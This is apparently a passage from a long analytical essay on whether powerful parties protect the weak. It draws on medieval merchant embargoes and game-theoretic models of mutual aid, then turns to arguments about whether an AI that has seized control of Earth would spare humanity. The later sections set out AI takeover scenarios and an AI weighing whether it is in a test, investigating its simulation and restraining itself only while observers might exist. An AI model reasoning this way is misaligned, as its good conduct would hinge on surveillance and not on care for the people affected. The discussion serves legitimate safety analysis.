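Four years later, after Norwegians had plundered a German ship, a group of German towns stopped sending food to Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. Bremen refused to take part, so the other towns shut its merchants out of every German trading office abroad. Norway gave in after a famine, though the people who starved had presumably not robbed the ship. When the Germans boycotted Bruges again in 1307, this time alone, the city agreed to terms and kept them.

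Historians and economists disagree about how much credit the guilds deserve for this. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, find that guilds had to be able to restrict their membership, but didn't need to force members to respect an embargo. Dessí and Ogilvie, in *Social Capital and Collusion*, reject the whole account. They point out that most guilds were local and never dealt with foreign rulers, and that a large trading center usually had half a dozen foreign guilds, which fought each other over privileges and were unlikely to boycott anyone together. In their view, rulers welcomed guilds because guilds paid them for monopolies, at the expense of everybody else.

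The criticism is serious for the claim about why guilds arose. It does less damage to the argument that a ruler can ignore one merchant but not all of them, for which the embargoes on Bruges are good evidence. But each of the 1,000 merchants in the example could withhold a small part of the trade that the city was afraid to lose, whereas the villagers would have nothing to withhold. Greif notes in his chapter that in present-day economies without the rule of law, the powerful often protect those who can repay them with business or political support, and leave others unprotected.

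### The vulnerability objection

Some philosophers hold a theory called justice as mutual advantage, in which the rules of justice are those that self-interested people all gain by keeping. The vulnerability objection is that this theory implies we owe nothing to people who can't contribute, though most of us think they need justice most.

The philosopher David Gauthier accepted this consequence in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In a passage Sugden quotes, he writes that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He advised readers whose intuitions conflicted with the theory to trust the theory. John Rawls rejected theories that reward bargaining power, writing that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice".

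Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, tries to defend the theory of justice as mutual advantage against the objection that it excludes people who cannot contribute. The objection assumes a "Contribution Requirement", that only people who contribute may share in the benefits. A system of mutual advantage must deny benefits to people who could contribute but refuse, because otherwise nobody would contribute. People who are unable to contribute haven't refused, so the system may include them.

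Vanderschraaf thinks the theory, which critics accuse of leaving people out, may even be too inclusive, because without the requirement it might also protect embryos and some animals. This problem arises because the theory allows many different rules, and self-interest doesn't determine which of them a society will have.

### The Provider-Recipient Game

*Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson, 2022) describes in detail a game that Vanderschraaf constructed to show that self-interested people could keep an inclusive rule. The game has no fixed end, and the players change partners every period.

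1. One player in each pair is the provider, who produces a good. Let us say it is worth 10 coins.
2. The other is the recipient, who may be active or inactive. Roles change at random, although some people may be inactive all their lives.
3. With an active recipient, the provider plays an ultimatum game, so a rejected offer destroys the good.
4. With an inactive recipient, the provider plays a dictator game.

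Everyone starts out innocent. A provider who offers an innocent partner less than half becomes guilty. The rule is to offer half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject any offer from a guilty one, even a generous offer.

Suppose you are the provider half the time, and half of all recipients are inactive. An innocent player gets 5 coins every period. If you keep all 10 when your partner is inactive, from then on other providers give you nothing and active recipients destroy what you produce. You then earn 10 coins only when you are the provider and your partner is inactive, which happens a quarter of the time, so you average 2.5 coins a period. Cheating therefore gains you 5 coins once and loses you 2.5 in every later period, which leaves you no better off if δ is at least two-thirds.

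Strangers punish the cheat later, when the cheat needs something from them, without any help from the inactive partner. They punish theft from someone helpless exactly as they would punish theft from one of themselves.

In this game, most people gain from the rule because they will sometimes be inactive. Vanderschraaf considers someone who meets only inactive recipients when providing. Even that person does better when providers share with everyone than when they share only with active partners, if they are inactive more than about 29 percent of the time.

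### A sick fund with 101 members

Sugden makes the same point with a simpler game. Before Britain had a welfare state, workers in some communities collected money for any workmate too ill to work. In Sugden's Mutual Aid Game, one randomly chosen worker falls ill each period and the others decide whether to contribute. Workers who fail to contribute when they should lose their good standing and get no help if they fall ill before contributing again. The group can include people who can never contribute just by treating them as always in good standing.

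Suppose the fund has 101 members, 20 of whom can never contribute. Each contribution takes c from the giver and is worth b to the sick member. An able member has a 1 in 101 chance of being ill, and then receives 80b from the other able members. The rest of the time the member pays c. On average, the fund is worth

(80b − 100c)/101

per period to each able member. This is more than zero, the value of having no fund, if b/c is above 1.25.

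If the able members excluded the other 20, they would receive as much when ill but would contribute less often. The fund would then be worth (80b − 80c)/101 to each of them, which is 20c/101, or about 0.2c, more per period. With c set at 1, the two funds compare as follows:

| b/c | Fund for everyone | Fund for able members only |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −0.04 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
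| 3 | 1.39 | 1.58 |

The threshold rises with the number of people who can't contribute. If there were 50 of them instead of 20, b/c would have to be above 2.

Once the inclusive fund exists, an able member who skips a contribution saves c but has a 1 in 101 chance of falling ill next period and losing 80b. With δ at 0.9, contributing is the better choice if b is at least about 1.4 times c. This holds whether or not the sick person could ever have repaid the help. The other members can easily punish a shirker, because refusing to help saves them money.

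### Why not leave them out?

An able member can't gain by breaking the inclusive rule alone, but all 81 would gain 0.2c a period by changing it together. Eriksson bases the main objection to Vanderschraaf on this difference. Self-interested people choosing a rule would want one that covers temporary illness, since anyone could fall ill, but they would have no reason to cover people they knew would never contribute. Vanderschraaf's punishments would sustain an inclusive rule, but the right punishments can sustain almost any rule, and Eriksson sees no reason why self-interested people would set up these.

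This seems right about what they would choose, provided they can tell who will never contribute. If they couldn't, they would have to choose between a fund for everyone and no fund, and they would choose the fund whenever b/c was above 1.25. In the example, excluding the 20 saves the able members about 16c per period in total, so it isn't worth doing if the checks cost more than that. Eriksson thinks that permanent and severe disabilities are usually easy to recognize today. But keeping track of who could contribute may not have been worth the trouble for our distant ancestors, which would help explain why people feel they should share with everyone.

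Eriksson also considers whether people who seem unable to contribute in fact contribute. Many do, and societies often create disabilities themselves, for example by building stairs instead of ramps. But adding ramps benefits everyone else only if the extra contributions are worth more than the ramps cost. Some philosophers suggest that the vulnerable contribute by giving love, or that they have standing because somebody who contributes loves them. Eriksson answers that this would leave people at the mercy of those they must please, and that disabled people's parents will usually die before them. In a later article in Swedish, Eriksson (2024) maintains that none of the replies to the vulnerability objection solves it.

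*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022) separates three objections that critics tend to treat as one: that a system of mutual advantage can't protect the vulnerable, that it doesn't guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them.

The sick fund shows that justice under the theory can extend to people who cannot pay. It also confirms that the theory doesn't guarantee this, since a fund only for able members is stable too. An example in which people happen to show concern for everyone doesn't answer those who believe that justice requires such concern in every relevant situation. Van Schoelandt accepts that the theory can't provide a guarantee, and says its defenders must argue that this is too much to demand of a conception of justice.

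The third complaint would matter most to the villagers, because it concerns what is likely to happen to them, but it has no general answer. People who are helpless only for a time are very likely to be protected. Van Schoelandt points out that hardly any society thinks people lose their claims to justice each night when they fall asleep, and mutual advantage explains this easily, because sleepers wake up. For people who will always be helpless, protection depends on how many of them there are, how easy they are to pick out, and whether the others want to exclude them.

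### Humanity to start the rule, interest to keep it

Sugden agrees with Eriksson that the able gain nothing from including people who can never contribute. Practices of mutual aid probably began as unspoken agreements between pairs of people who could help each other, and nobody would have made one with a person who couldn't. But once such a practice exists, people can easily move from thinking that everyone who isn't sick should contribute to thinking that everyone should contribute if they can. It would also be inhumane to refuse people vital insurance because, through no fault of their own, they can't meet the entry requirements.

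Once the wider rule is in place, self-interest is enough to make each person follow it. People also come to expect each other to follow it and resent those who don't, and bystanders sympathize with the resentment. Sugden thinks that, for Hume, this is all a moral obligation is. It then matters very little whether the obligation counts as one of justice or of humanity.

This is the most promising account of how people with nothing to trade could get reliable protection, because it requires so little kindness from any one person. Someone giving a sick member the same support alone would have to give up 80c. Under the rule, each able member's kindness only has to be worth 0.2c per period.

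Kindness has to sustain the rule as well as start it. The 81 able members could vote every year to drop the other 20, and self-interest would favor this each time. Each member would then follow the new rule out of self-interest, just as they would have followed the old one. The 20 are protected because the others either don't propose the change or vote against it when someone does.

### Do people punish on behalf of strangers?

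Refusing to help a shirker saves money, but punishing one usually requires a sacrifice. In *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004), the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested whether uninvolved people would make that sacrifice. One player, the dictator, had 100 points and could share them with a recipient who had none. A third player had 50 points and could spend some of them to punish the dictator, who lost 3 points for each point spent.

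Almost two-thirds of these third parties punished dictators who gave less than half, and they punished more when the dictator gave less. A dictator who gave nothing lost about 42 points on average, leaving 58, which is still more than the 50 a fair dictator kept. So a single outsider was willing to act for a powerless stranger, but didn't punish enough to make selfishness unprofitable. Two outsiders would have, if each had still spent as much on punishment when the other was present.

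Fehr and Fischbacher also found that people punish much more severely when they lost money themselves. A weak party that cannot punish therefore has to rely on others who are less keen to do so.

For *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran a similar game in 15 societies, including farmers and hunter-gatherers. Some people in every society paid to punish unequal offers, but their number varied widely. There was more of this punishment in larger societies (Frank Marlowe and colleagues, *More 'altruistic' punishment in larger societies*, 2008). In very small communities, people seem to leave the response mostly to the victim, so a victim who can't respond has little protection.

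The psychologists Eric Pedersen, Robert Kurzban and Michael McCullough (2013) doubt that outsiders care as much as these games suggest. Fehr and Fischbacher had asked third parties to say in advance how they would respond to each possible gift. In *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, Pedersen and colleagues instead had participants respond to unfairness they had just experienced or witnessed. The victims punished it, but the witnesses did not, and the witnesses felt more envy of the unfair person's gains than moral anger. Further experiments suggested that people who imagine an injustice overestimate how angry it would make them.

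So the villagers would be unwise to count on spontaneous anger from passing strangers. A rule like the merchants' association's depends less on such anger, because members punish to keep their own place in the association.

In most of these games, the person punished can't retaliate. Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) allowed retaliation in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*. People became less willing to punish those who contributed nothing to a common fund, cooperation broke down, and groups ended up with less than groups that had no punishment at all. Those players were equals, and an outsider who considers punishing a powerful landowner has more to fear than they did.

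### When the strong party is stronger than everyone else

The guild could withhold trade, and the sick fund could withhold help. Neither threat works on a party that needs nothing from the enforcers. A worker who was certain never to fall ill would pay c in nearly every period and lose nothing by losing good standing. A self-interested worker in that position would leave the fund, whether or not it included people who couldn't contribute.

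Hume thought large societies need governments to enforce the rules of justice. A government can fine a landowner who starves a village. But as *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* points out, a government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to take it. The villagers would then need someone else to enforce the rules against the government.

Somebody can usually restrain a human ruler. Hume observed in *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. A king is stronger than any subject but needs soldiers and tax collectors, and if enough of them refuse to rob the helpless, he can't do it. A soldier who refuses alone will be punished, so each needs to expect that others will refuse too. Rulers work hard to prevent this kind of coordination. When the German towns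 boycotted Bruges in 1358, the city tried to break the embargo by offering Cologne special privileges. Cologne declined, and Bruges gave in two years later, but another town might have accepted.

A party that was stronger than all the others together, and didn't depend on their obedience, would have no need to divide them and could ignore an embargo. If the outsiders still had some power to hurt it, their threats on the villagers' behalf might make things worse by giving it a reason to eliminate the outsiders too.

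A powerful party that is not yet too strong to be punished might want others to be able to punish it, so that they will trust it. Greif argues that medieval rulers helped foreign merchants to organize because merchants wouldn't come without some assurance of safety. Edward I of England complained in 1283 that many were staying away for this reason. A rising power could likewise help others set up courts or alliances that it would find hard to defy later, and agree that these should also protect people who have nothing to trade. It has a selfish reason to do so only while it needs the others' trust, so they would have to make the arrangement strong enough to last after that.

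## Uncertainty about who is watching and who is strongest

A landowner who needed no customers, lenders or allies would be out of reach of everyone considered so far, but might not know it. Suppose a stranger walks up the valley each spring, and there is a 2 percent chance that the stranger is a magistrate in disguise, who would confiscate land worth 200 coins on finding the village without water. Keeping the water then loses the landowner 0.02 × 200 = 4 coins on average, and brings in only 2. If p is the chance that such an observer exists and W is what its response is worth to the strong party, restraint pays if

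pW > c

But the stranger might instead be a royal surveyor, with orders to fine any landlord who gives away water that the king's mills could use. With p′ and W′ for observers who reward the opposite conduct, restraint pays only if

pW − p′W′ > c

If there is a 1 percent chance of a surveyor who would fine the landowner 150 coins, the left side is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, and the landowner still opens the sluice. If the chance is 2 percent, the left side falls to 1, and the landowner keeps the sluice shut.

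The landowner knew the merchants and tenants who might hear about the sluice. Here the landowner has to guess whether anyone is watching and what they want. An observer counts toward p only if it will find out what the strong party did, cares about it, and can respond in a way the strong party would welcome or want to avoid.

### Strangers met later

A party can be stronger than everyone it has met and still meet someone stronger later. Athens, for example, was at Sparta's mercy eleven years after it besieged Melos.

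Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) applies the idea to an AI that has taken over the Earth. Turchin compares the AI to a hitchhiker stranded in the desert, whom a driver rescues in return for a promise of payment in town. Once in town, the hitchhiker gains by leaving without paying. Similarly, people created the AI but can no longer make it do anything for them in return. Turchin argues that if the AI killed them and an alien AI later found out, the alien AI might not trust it in any other deal.

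This argument requires aliens, and in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks it far from certain that the observable universe contains any. The aliens would also have to learn the truth from an AI that might have had millions of years to alter the evidence. Much stronger aliens would have little reason to care, because they would never be at the AI's mercy. The argument works best for strangers of about equal strength who are considering a deal that depends on trust.

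Strangers might also value the weak party for its own sake and pay the powerful agent for it. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares accepts that an AI might plausibly save records of human brains and sell them to aliens. But a buyer who will accept records gives the AI no reason to spare anyone. The AI could scan everybody and then use the Earth for something else, just as a landowner could write down the village's songs for a collector and still keep the water.

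### A precedent for successors

The strong party may also create agents who will later be stronger than it is. The landowner will grow old and depend on heirs who have seen, every spring, how the estate treats people who can do nothing for it. Suppose a comfortable old age is worth 100 coins in today's terms. Opening the sluice forever costs 20, so it is worthwhile if the example raises the chance that the heirs will be kind by more than 20 percentage points.

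Turchin describes a similar problem for AI. A self-improving AI will build more capable successors, and it will find it as hard to be sure of their loyalty as its makers found it to be sure of its own. He expects it to test each candidate in a simulated world and reject any that turn on their creators. Since the successor will later be too strong to supervise, the AI will want it to be kind whether or not it is watched, and whoever created it.

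The argument that the parent should spare its own makers, so as not to teach its successors that creators are disposable, suits people and their heirs better than machines that design each other. It assumes that successors copy what their makers did. Human children often do, but an AI that can choose its successor's goals could make the successor loyal to it and ruthless to everyone else. If the AI can't choose those goals reliably, it has a reason to train its successor to be kind, but it could do that without teaching it how it treated its own makers.

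### Inside a test

Turchin's tests also raise the possibility that the strong party is itself being tested. In 2007 Rolf Nelson publicly promised on an online message board that if humans ever built a friendly superintelligence, it would put copies of the hostile AIs they might have built instead in simulated worlds. It would then switch off any copy that destroyed the simulated humanity. A real hostile AI that knew of the promise couldn't be sure it wasn't one of the copies.

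Commenters on *How to deter a rogue AI*, a post about Nelson's idea, worked out when the promise would deter an AI that only wants to finish one long calculation. Suppose the AI has a 98 percent chance of finishing if it leaves the Earth alone, and a 99 percent chance if it takes the Earth apart for computing power. If it takes the Earth apart in a simulation, it never finishes. Taking the Earth apart is better only if 0.99 times the chance that its world is real is more than 0.98, so a chance of just over 1 percent that it is in a simulation is enough to deter it.

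One commenter objected that, before looking at the outside world, the AI could alter itself so that it couldn't understand such threats. Another replied that this won't help against someone who carries out the threat regardless. A more serious problem is that many possible AIs would have nothing to lose in a simulation. An AI that wants as many real paperclips as possible won't mind if someone switches off a world of simulated ones. Donald Hobson told Turchin that such an AI will act as if its world is real, because its actions matter only in that case.

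David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, deals with this by offering payment outside the simulation. He credits Nelson, and also Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which discusses a related idea under the name "anthropic capture". His proposal is for a future in which humans have built a superintelligence that does what they want and have settled much of the universe:

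1. They run many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI, convincing enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over.
2. An AI passes the test if it prevents other dangerous AIs, otherwise leaves people unharmed, and then rewrites itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
3. An AI that passes gets 10 planets in the real universe. One that fails gets, at best, a server to run on.

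Suppose the AI wants only paperclips. It loses one planet by sparing humans if its world is real, and gains ten if its world is a simulation. If x is the chance that it is in a simulation, it should spare them when 10x > 1 − x, so x must be above 1/11, or about 9 percent. Matolcsi says the plan involves no trick, despite the title. People in the worlds where things go well give up some of their resources so that people in the worlds where things go badly survive.

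The AI might prefer to spare everyone for now, study the world, and take the Earth later if it decided that nobody was watching. Bostrom notes more generally that some self-interested reasons for obeying norms depend on uncertainty, so an agent may lose those reasons as it learns more. Matolcsi's rules are meant to prevent this delay, because an AI fails if it starts to investigate whether it is in a simulation before it has bound itself. A real AI would therefore have to bind itself before it knew whether it was in a simulation. It would then go on sparing humans even after it had conquered so much of space that a simulation seemed absurd.

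This works only if an AI can be strong enough to take over the world and still be unable to tell whether the world is real. One commenter on Nelson's idea thought that a very capable AI might notice small discrepancies, or work out that detailed simulations would take an implausible amount of resources. Another answered that an agent that had always lived in a simulation wouldn't know how much detail to expect from reality. That gives the AI a good reason to remain unsure, but it doesn't justify putting the chance of a simulation as high as 9 percent.

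### Will anyone pay?

Suppose that, among civilizations like ours, humans keep control of AI in one case out of 100. AIs with a policy of sparing humans then give up 99 planets for every civilization that can reward them. Each civilization where humans keep control has to offer more than 99 planets to make the policy worthwhile for the AIs, for example by running ten simulations with a prize of 10 planets each.

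Soares thinks the odds may be far worse. If the basic facts about AI have already more or less settled what will happen to us, perhaps fewer than one in 2⁷⁵ of the possible histories that branch off from the present turn out well. At those odds, the survivors couldn't get back a single star in exchange for everything they owned. Matolcsi replies that any civilization enough like ours to have had the same worry could make the offer, even if it doesn't share our recent history. Soares answers that such distant civilizations would have a vast number of other lost populations to rescue and little to spare for us.

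After the two discussed the matter further in private, Soares conceded in the comments on Matolcsi's post that if the simulations are convincing, hostile AIs should generally be willing to accept the trades simulators offer. He had earlier written that he thought kind aliens were more likely than humans to be the ones who reward the AIs.

People who could keep the promise might still choose not to. Once they were safe, the fear that prompted it would be gone, and giving ten planets for one is a bad deal for anyone who wants as many happy lives as possible. Matolcsi promises to give up the planets anyway. Wei Dai, another commenter, doubts that anyone can bind their future self, and compares the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi answers that a rich adult probably would honor a childhood promise to spend one hundred-millionth of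 a fortune on action figures. This seems the better argument, since the plan needs only a few sentimental people with large estates. But it assumes future society will let them use their planets as they like.

Payers can also decide what they are buying. Matolcsi would give 10 planets if the AI left people alone on Earth, but only 2 if it killed them and ran copies of their minds on a computer. An AI that could sell him records for 2 planets would gain another 8 by leaving one planet, Earth, to living people. This answers the problem of the buyer who is content with records, provided the payers share Matolcsi's preference for living people.

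Another commenter pointed out that a hostile AI that had won could also run simulations, in which young AIs do as they please, to reassure its earlier self that it needn't worry about humans. If such AIs win 99 times out of 100, they have the resources to run many more simulations than humans can. Matolcsi replies that the simulations take few resources, while the prizes take a lot. Some humans would happily give ten planets to save the Earth, but an AI that wants only paperclips would never give ten planets to gain one.

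### The cosmic host

Bostrom considers these possible observers together. He uses the term "cosmic host" for the entity or group whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale of everything that exists. It might consist of civilizations that span galaxies, superintelligences, people running simulations, or gods. He thinks there probably is a host, because one could exist in several separate ways. For example, if the universe is infinite, as some astronomical evidence suggests, it contains infinitely many advanced civilizations. Humans might also create part of the host by building a superintelligence.

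The host could influence places it can't reach. Suppose a distant AI cares about how many paperclips exist anywhere. A member of the host could make some in its own region if it predicted that the AI would behave well, and an AI that expected this would have a reason to behave well. Members of the host might also share norms, as countries share the Geneva Conventions, either because they have come to want similar things or because each considers what the others are likely to choose.

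Bostrom thinks we would have moral as well as self-interested reasons to respect such norms. In his example, everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment has asked to keep the window open, and you may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to keep it closed. Members of the host would probably also know far more than we do, which might be a reason to defer to them on moral questions. He recommends that humans, and any superintelligence they build, approach the host with humility.

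A party that takes this seriously will stop thinking of itself as the strongest. But it may still not spare the weak, because the norms of the powerful may not protect them. A county's landowners can be polite to each other and have no rules about villages. Bostrom lists several ways in which the host might weigh its members' interests, including one vote per person, one vote per joule of available energy, and more votes for more powerful civilizations. Under the last two, the weak would count for almost nothing. He also considers a host made up mostly of AIs that turned out differently from what their makers intended. If these AIs all had the same goal, they might well want our AI to go wrong in the same way.

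Bostrom guesses that the host would favor newcomers who are modest, lawful and cooperative, which is plausible for dealings between members. *What can we say about the cosmic host?* objects that the whole idea rests on assumptions that need better grounding, about what would motivate AIs and aliens and whether they would come to think alike.

### Observers who want opposite things

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that it is sensible to believe in God, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs anything a believer gives up. A standard reply is that some possible gods might reward people for believing in Pascal's God and others might punish them for it, and if we have no idea which is more likely, the two possibilities cancel out. Unseen observers raise the same difficulty, because a simulator could be testing AIs for kindness or looking for the AI that pursues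 its goals most efficiently.

Turchin answers that the two choices aren't symmetrical, because an AI that spares humans can still kill them later but can't undo killing them. This is a good reason to delay an irreversible act while there is still something to learn, but it protects humans only until the AI is satisfied that nobody is watching. It also protects them less if the AI keeps good enough records to bring people back. One section of Turchin's message is headed "Kill us in reversible way".

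Bostrom suggests that conflict within the host might not matter so much, because two countries at war may both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop. Observers with opposite aims could likewise support the same rules about how to treat others. But they would agree on a rule that protects the weak only if enough of them cared about the weak or feared becoming weak.

If the opposed observers don't cancel out exactly, even a small difference between them can matter when c is tiny. Let c be one billionth of an AI's resources. That is the top of Paul Christiano's range for what an AI would gain by killing humans. It is also about what an AI would lose if sparing them delayed its expansion into space by five years, since Toby Ord, whom Matolcsi cites, estimates that each year of delay puts one five-billionth of the reachable universe out of reach. Suppose any observer's response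 would be worth a millionth of the AI's resources. If all the observers favor restraint, it pays as long as the chance that there is one is more than one in a thousand. If some favor the opposite, the result looks like this:

| Chance of an observer who rewards restraint | Chance of one who rewards taking | AI's expected gain from restraint, in billionths of its resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 10 − 0 − 1 = 9 |
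| 1% | 0.8% | 10 − 8 − 1 = 1 |
| 1% | 1% | 10 − 10 − 1 = −1 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 10 − 11 − 1 = −2 |

If the stake rises from a millionth of the AI's resources to a thousandth, the second row becomes a gain of 1,999 billionths and the last row a loss of 1,001. The 1 billionth that the AI gives up through restraint hardly affects either figure, so the decision depends almost entirely on which kind of observer is more likely. A tiny c therefore lets a slight difference in likelihood doom the weak party as easily as save it, though people who point out that c is tiny usually mean it as reassurance.

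There is some reason to expect that possible observers would, on balance, favor restraint. Most imaginable observers don't care about humans and would offer no incentive either way. Those who do care may well belong to species that were once weak themselves, and it is harder to think of any who would reward harming humans. Matolcsi adds that humanity's descendants have at least as good a reason to simulate this period as hostile AIs do.

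But an observer can bid against us without being cruel. Soares imagines an AI in another world that offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if our world's AI turns its own last planet into staples. If that planet is Earth, the offer raises c, just as a profitable mill made the village's water more expensive to give away.

An AI might also ignore very small probabilities, since otherwise anybody could control it by inventing a large enough reward. Turchin replies that the probability isn't very small. He puts the chance that the AI is in a simulation at 0.5, the chance that the simulation is testing its behavior at 0.1, and the chance that the test is about how it treats its creators at 0.1. The product is 0.005, and he thinks that looking after humans would take less than a millionth of the AI's resources. The numbers are guesses, but his conclusion would still hold if the product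 were hundreds of times too high. He leaves out the chance that the AI would fail some other test by sparing humans, and the table shows how much depends on that.

The argument is much weaker for the villagers. The landowner would give up a fifth of the stream's yearly earnings, rather than a billionth. The landowner would open the sluice only if there were more than a 2 percent chance of a hidden judge who could confiscate everything the stream will ever earn, which is worth 100 coins today. The landowner can also ask around to find out who the stranger is.

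## Reasons that need no observer: correlated decisions and care for the weak

Suppose the landowner is sure that nobody who matters will ever hear what happened at the sluice. The reasons that depended on someone's response no longer apply, which leaves two. The landowner's choice may be evidence about what others who think the same way will choose, or the landowner may care whether the villagers eat.

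### Two players who reason alike

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invited twenty friends to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma for real money. Each friend made a single choice, to cooperate or defect, which applied to their games with all nineteen others. In each pair, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Everyone would therefore get $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all twenty defected.

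In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), Hofstadter argues that his friends should have cooperated. Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. If the dilemma also has a right answer, twenty good reasoners will all find it, so they will either all cooperate or all defect. Each gets $57 if they all cooperate and $19 if they all defect, so they should cooperate. Hofstadter calls people who reason this way, and count on each other to do so, "superrational".

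One objection is that the others may have already sealed their answers in envelopes, and whatever they wrote, you get more by defecting. Hofstadter replies that if this argument persuades you, it has probably persuaded the others too. Similarly, a child who finds a mistake in her division changes her mind about what the other child wrote, even though her discovery has no effect on that child's answer.

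Philosophers still disagree about this. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, which is to defect. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news to learn you had done, which is to cooperate if your partner is similar enough to you. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also favor cooperating, under their own "functional decision theory". A philosopher who refereed their paper for a journal argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the theory is wrong, and explains why academics have been slow to accept it. The case for cooperating is strongest when the players are most alike. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) gives the example of two artificial agents with identical source code. Such an agent could hardly expect to defect while its copy cooperates.

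Less similarity may be enough. If your partner makes the same choice as you with probability m, whichever you choose, cooperating is worth 3m and defecting is worth 5 − 4m. Cooperating is better if m is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

Hofstadter's friends fell well short of that. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, and six cooperated and got $15 each. Two friends picked at random had a 56 percent chance of having made the same choice, about what chance would produce. Robert Axelrod, who had run the tournaments that tit for tat won, defected without hesitation. Some of the cooperators hadn't followed Hofstadter's reasoning either. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want to go on record as a defector.

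### Why this doesn't help the villagers directly

If the villagers reason exactly as the landowner does, the landowner's decision to keep the water is evidence that they would keep it too if they controlled the sluice. But they don't control it, and nothing they choose can hurt or help the landowner. Hofstadter's question of which choice is better for you if everybody makes it doesn't apply here, because only one party is choosing.

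*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) tries to extend superrational thinking to games in which the players' positions differ. It begins with a telepathic race from *Star Trek*. Two of its members would cooperate because neither can change plans without the other changing theirs too. Telepathy wouldn't save the villagers, because none of their plans affects the landowner's income.

David Gauthier's theory of "constrained maximization", from *Morals by Agreement*, has the same limit. Gauthier's cooperators don't need to be alike, but they need some ability to read each other's character. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people who seem likely to cooperate, provided both do better than if nobody cooperated, while a straightforward maximizer takes the best option every time.

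Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers and half are straightforward maximizers, and the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two constrained maximizers recognize each other 80 percent of the time, and a straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one 20 percent of the time. Constrained maximizers then average 1.7 and straightforward ones 1.4, so a selfish person would benefit from becoming a constrained maximizer. But the landowner does best when nobody cooperates, so a constrained maximizer in that position keeps the water.

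### A policy for either position

The villagers face no choice like the landowner's, but other strong parties do. The landowner may one day be at the mercy of a baron who neither knows nor cares what happened to the village. If the two reason alike, the landowner's decision to spare people who can't respond is some evidence that the baron will spare the landowner.

Let w be the chance that you turn out to be the weak one, and B what being spared would then be worth to you. Let m now be the amount by which your decision to spare the weak raises the chance that a stronger party decides likewise. A policy of sparing the weak is worth adopting if

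wmB > (1 − w)c

If being spared would be worth 10 coins a year to the landowner, and c is still 2, the policy needs this much correlation:

| Chance of being the weak one (w) | The policy pays if m is above |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 25% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 1.8, which is impossible |

The villagers gain from such a policy without having to do anything or reason as anyone else does. But the argument for it depends on three doubtful premises.

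This argument requires the strong party to be genuinely unsure of its position. John Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice as if they didn't know their place in society, and most people would then want the weak protected. But a landowner with guards at the sluice knows his place, and if he is selfish, he has no reason to pretend otherwise. He can be unsure only about whether he will meet a more powerful baron.

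Even a good chance of that isn't enough on its own, because B also has to be much larger than c. This is true for people, since water is worth more to someone who would otherwise starve, but not for an AI that only wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If a stronger agent left that AI a billionth of its resources, the AI would gain as many paperclips as it gives up when it leaves a billionth to somebody else. B then equals c, so even with perfect correlation the policy benefits the AI only if it is more likely to be weak than strong.

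The argument also works only if other strong parties reason alike and reach the same policy. A landowner clever enough to follow it might notice a narrower policy of sparing only other landowners. If the baron adopts that policy too, the landowner is just as safe and still has the water. The broad policy is better only if the landowner can't find a narrower one that the baron would also adopt. That might be true if the baron is so much more powerful than everyone else that landowners and villagers look much the same, but villagers would be unwise to count on it.

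There is another reason to doubt that powerful agents make decisions this way. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that an agent can do best by the standard of such a decision theory without gaining more material resources than others, so the strongest agent may have become strongest by ignoring correlations between decisions.

Finally, the strong party must keep to the policy after learning that it is strong. Suppose the landowner becomes king and is certain that nobody stronger exists. Then w is zero and the inequality fails. Keeping the water would still be evidence that other rulers rob their weak neighbors, but none of those rulers can hurt the king. Some decision theorists think an agent should carry out the policy it would have chosen before it knew its position. An agent that disagrees will spare the weak only while it is unsure whether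 anyone stronger exists, unless it bound itself to the policy beforehand.

### Cooperation between places that never make contact

An agent whose goals reach beyond its own surroundings may always have a stake in both the strong and the weak position. An AI that cares about paperclips everywhere could rule its own galaxy and still have a lot to gain from rulers elsewhere with other goals.

This is the idea behind evidential cooperation in large worlds, which Caspar Oesterheld set out in 2017. If the universe is vast or infinite, it probably contains many agents who reason much as we do but want different things, in regions that can never affect each other. An agent that spent some of its resources on the others' goals would gain evidence that they were doing the same for its own.

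Treutlein works out how large the gains could be. Suppose there are two goals, and that spending on either one brings diminishing returns, so that its value rises with the square root of what an agent spends on it. An agent who believes that a fraction p of the others have the other goal, and expects them to think the same about its own, gets these results from a fair compromise:

| Share of others with the other goal (p) | Share of resources each gives to it | Each agent's gain |
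|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.005% |

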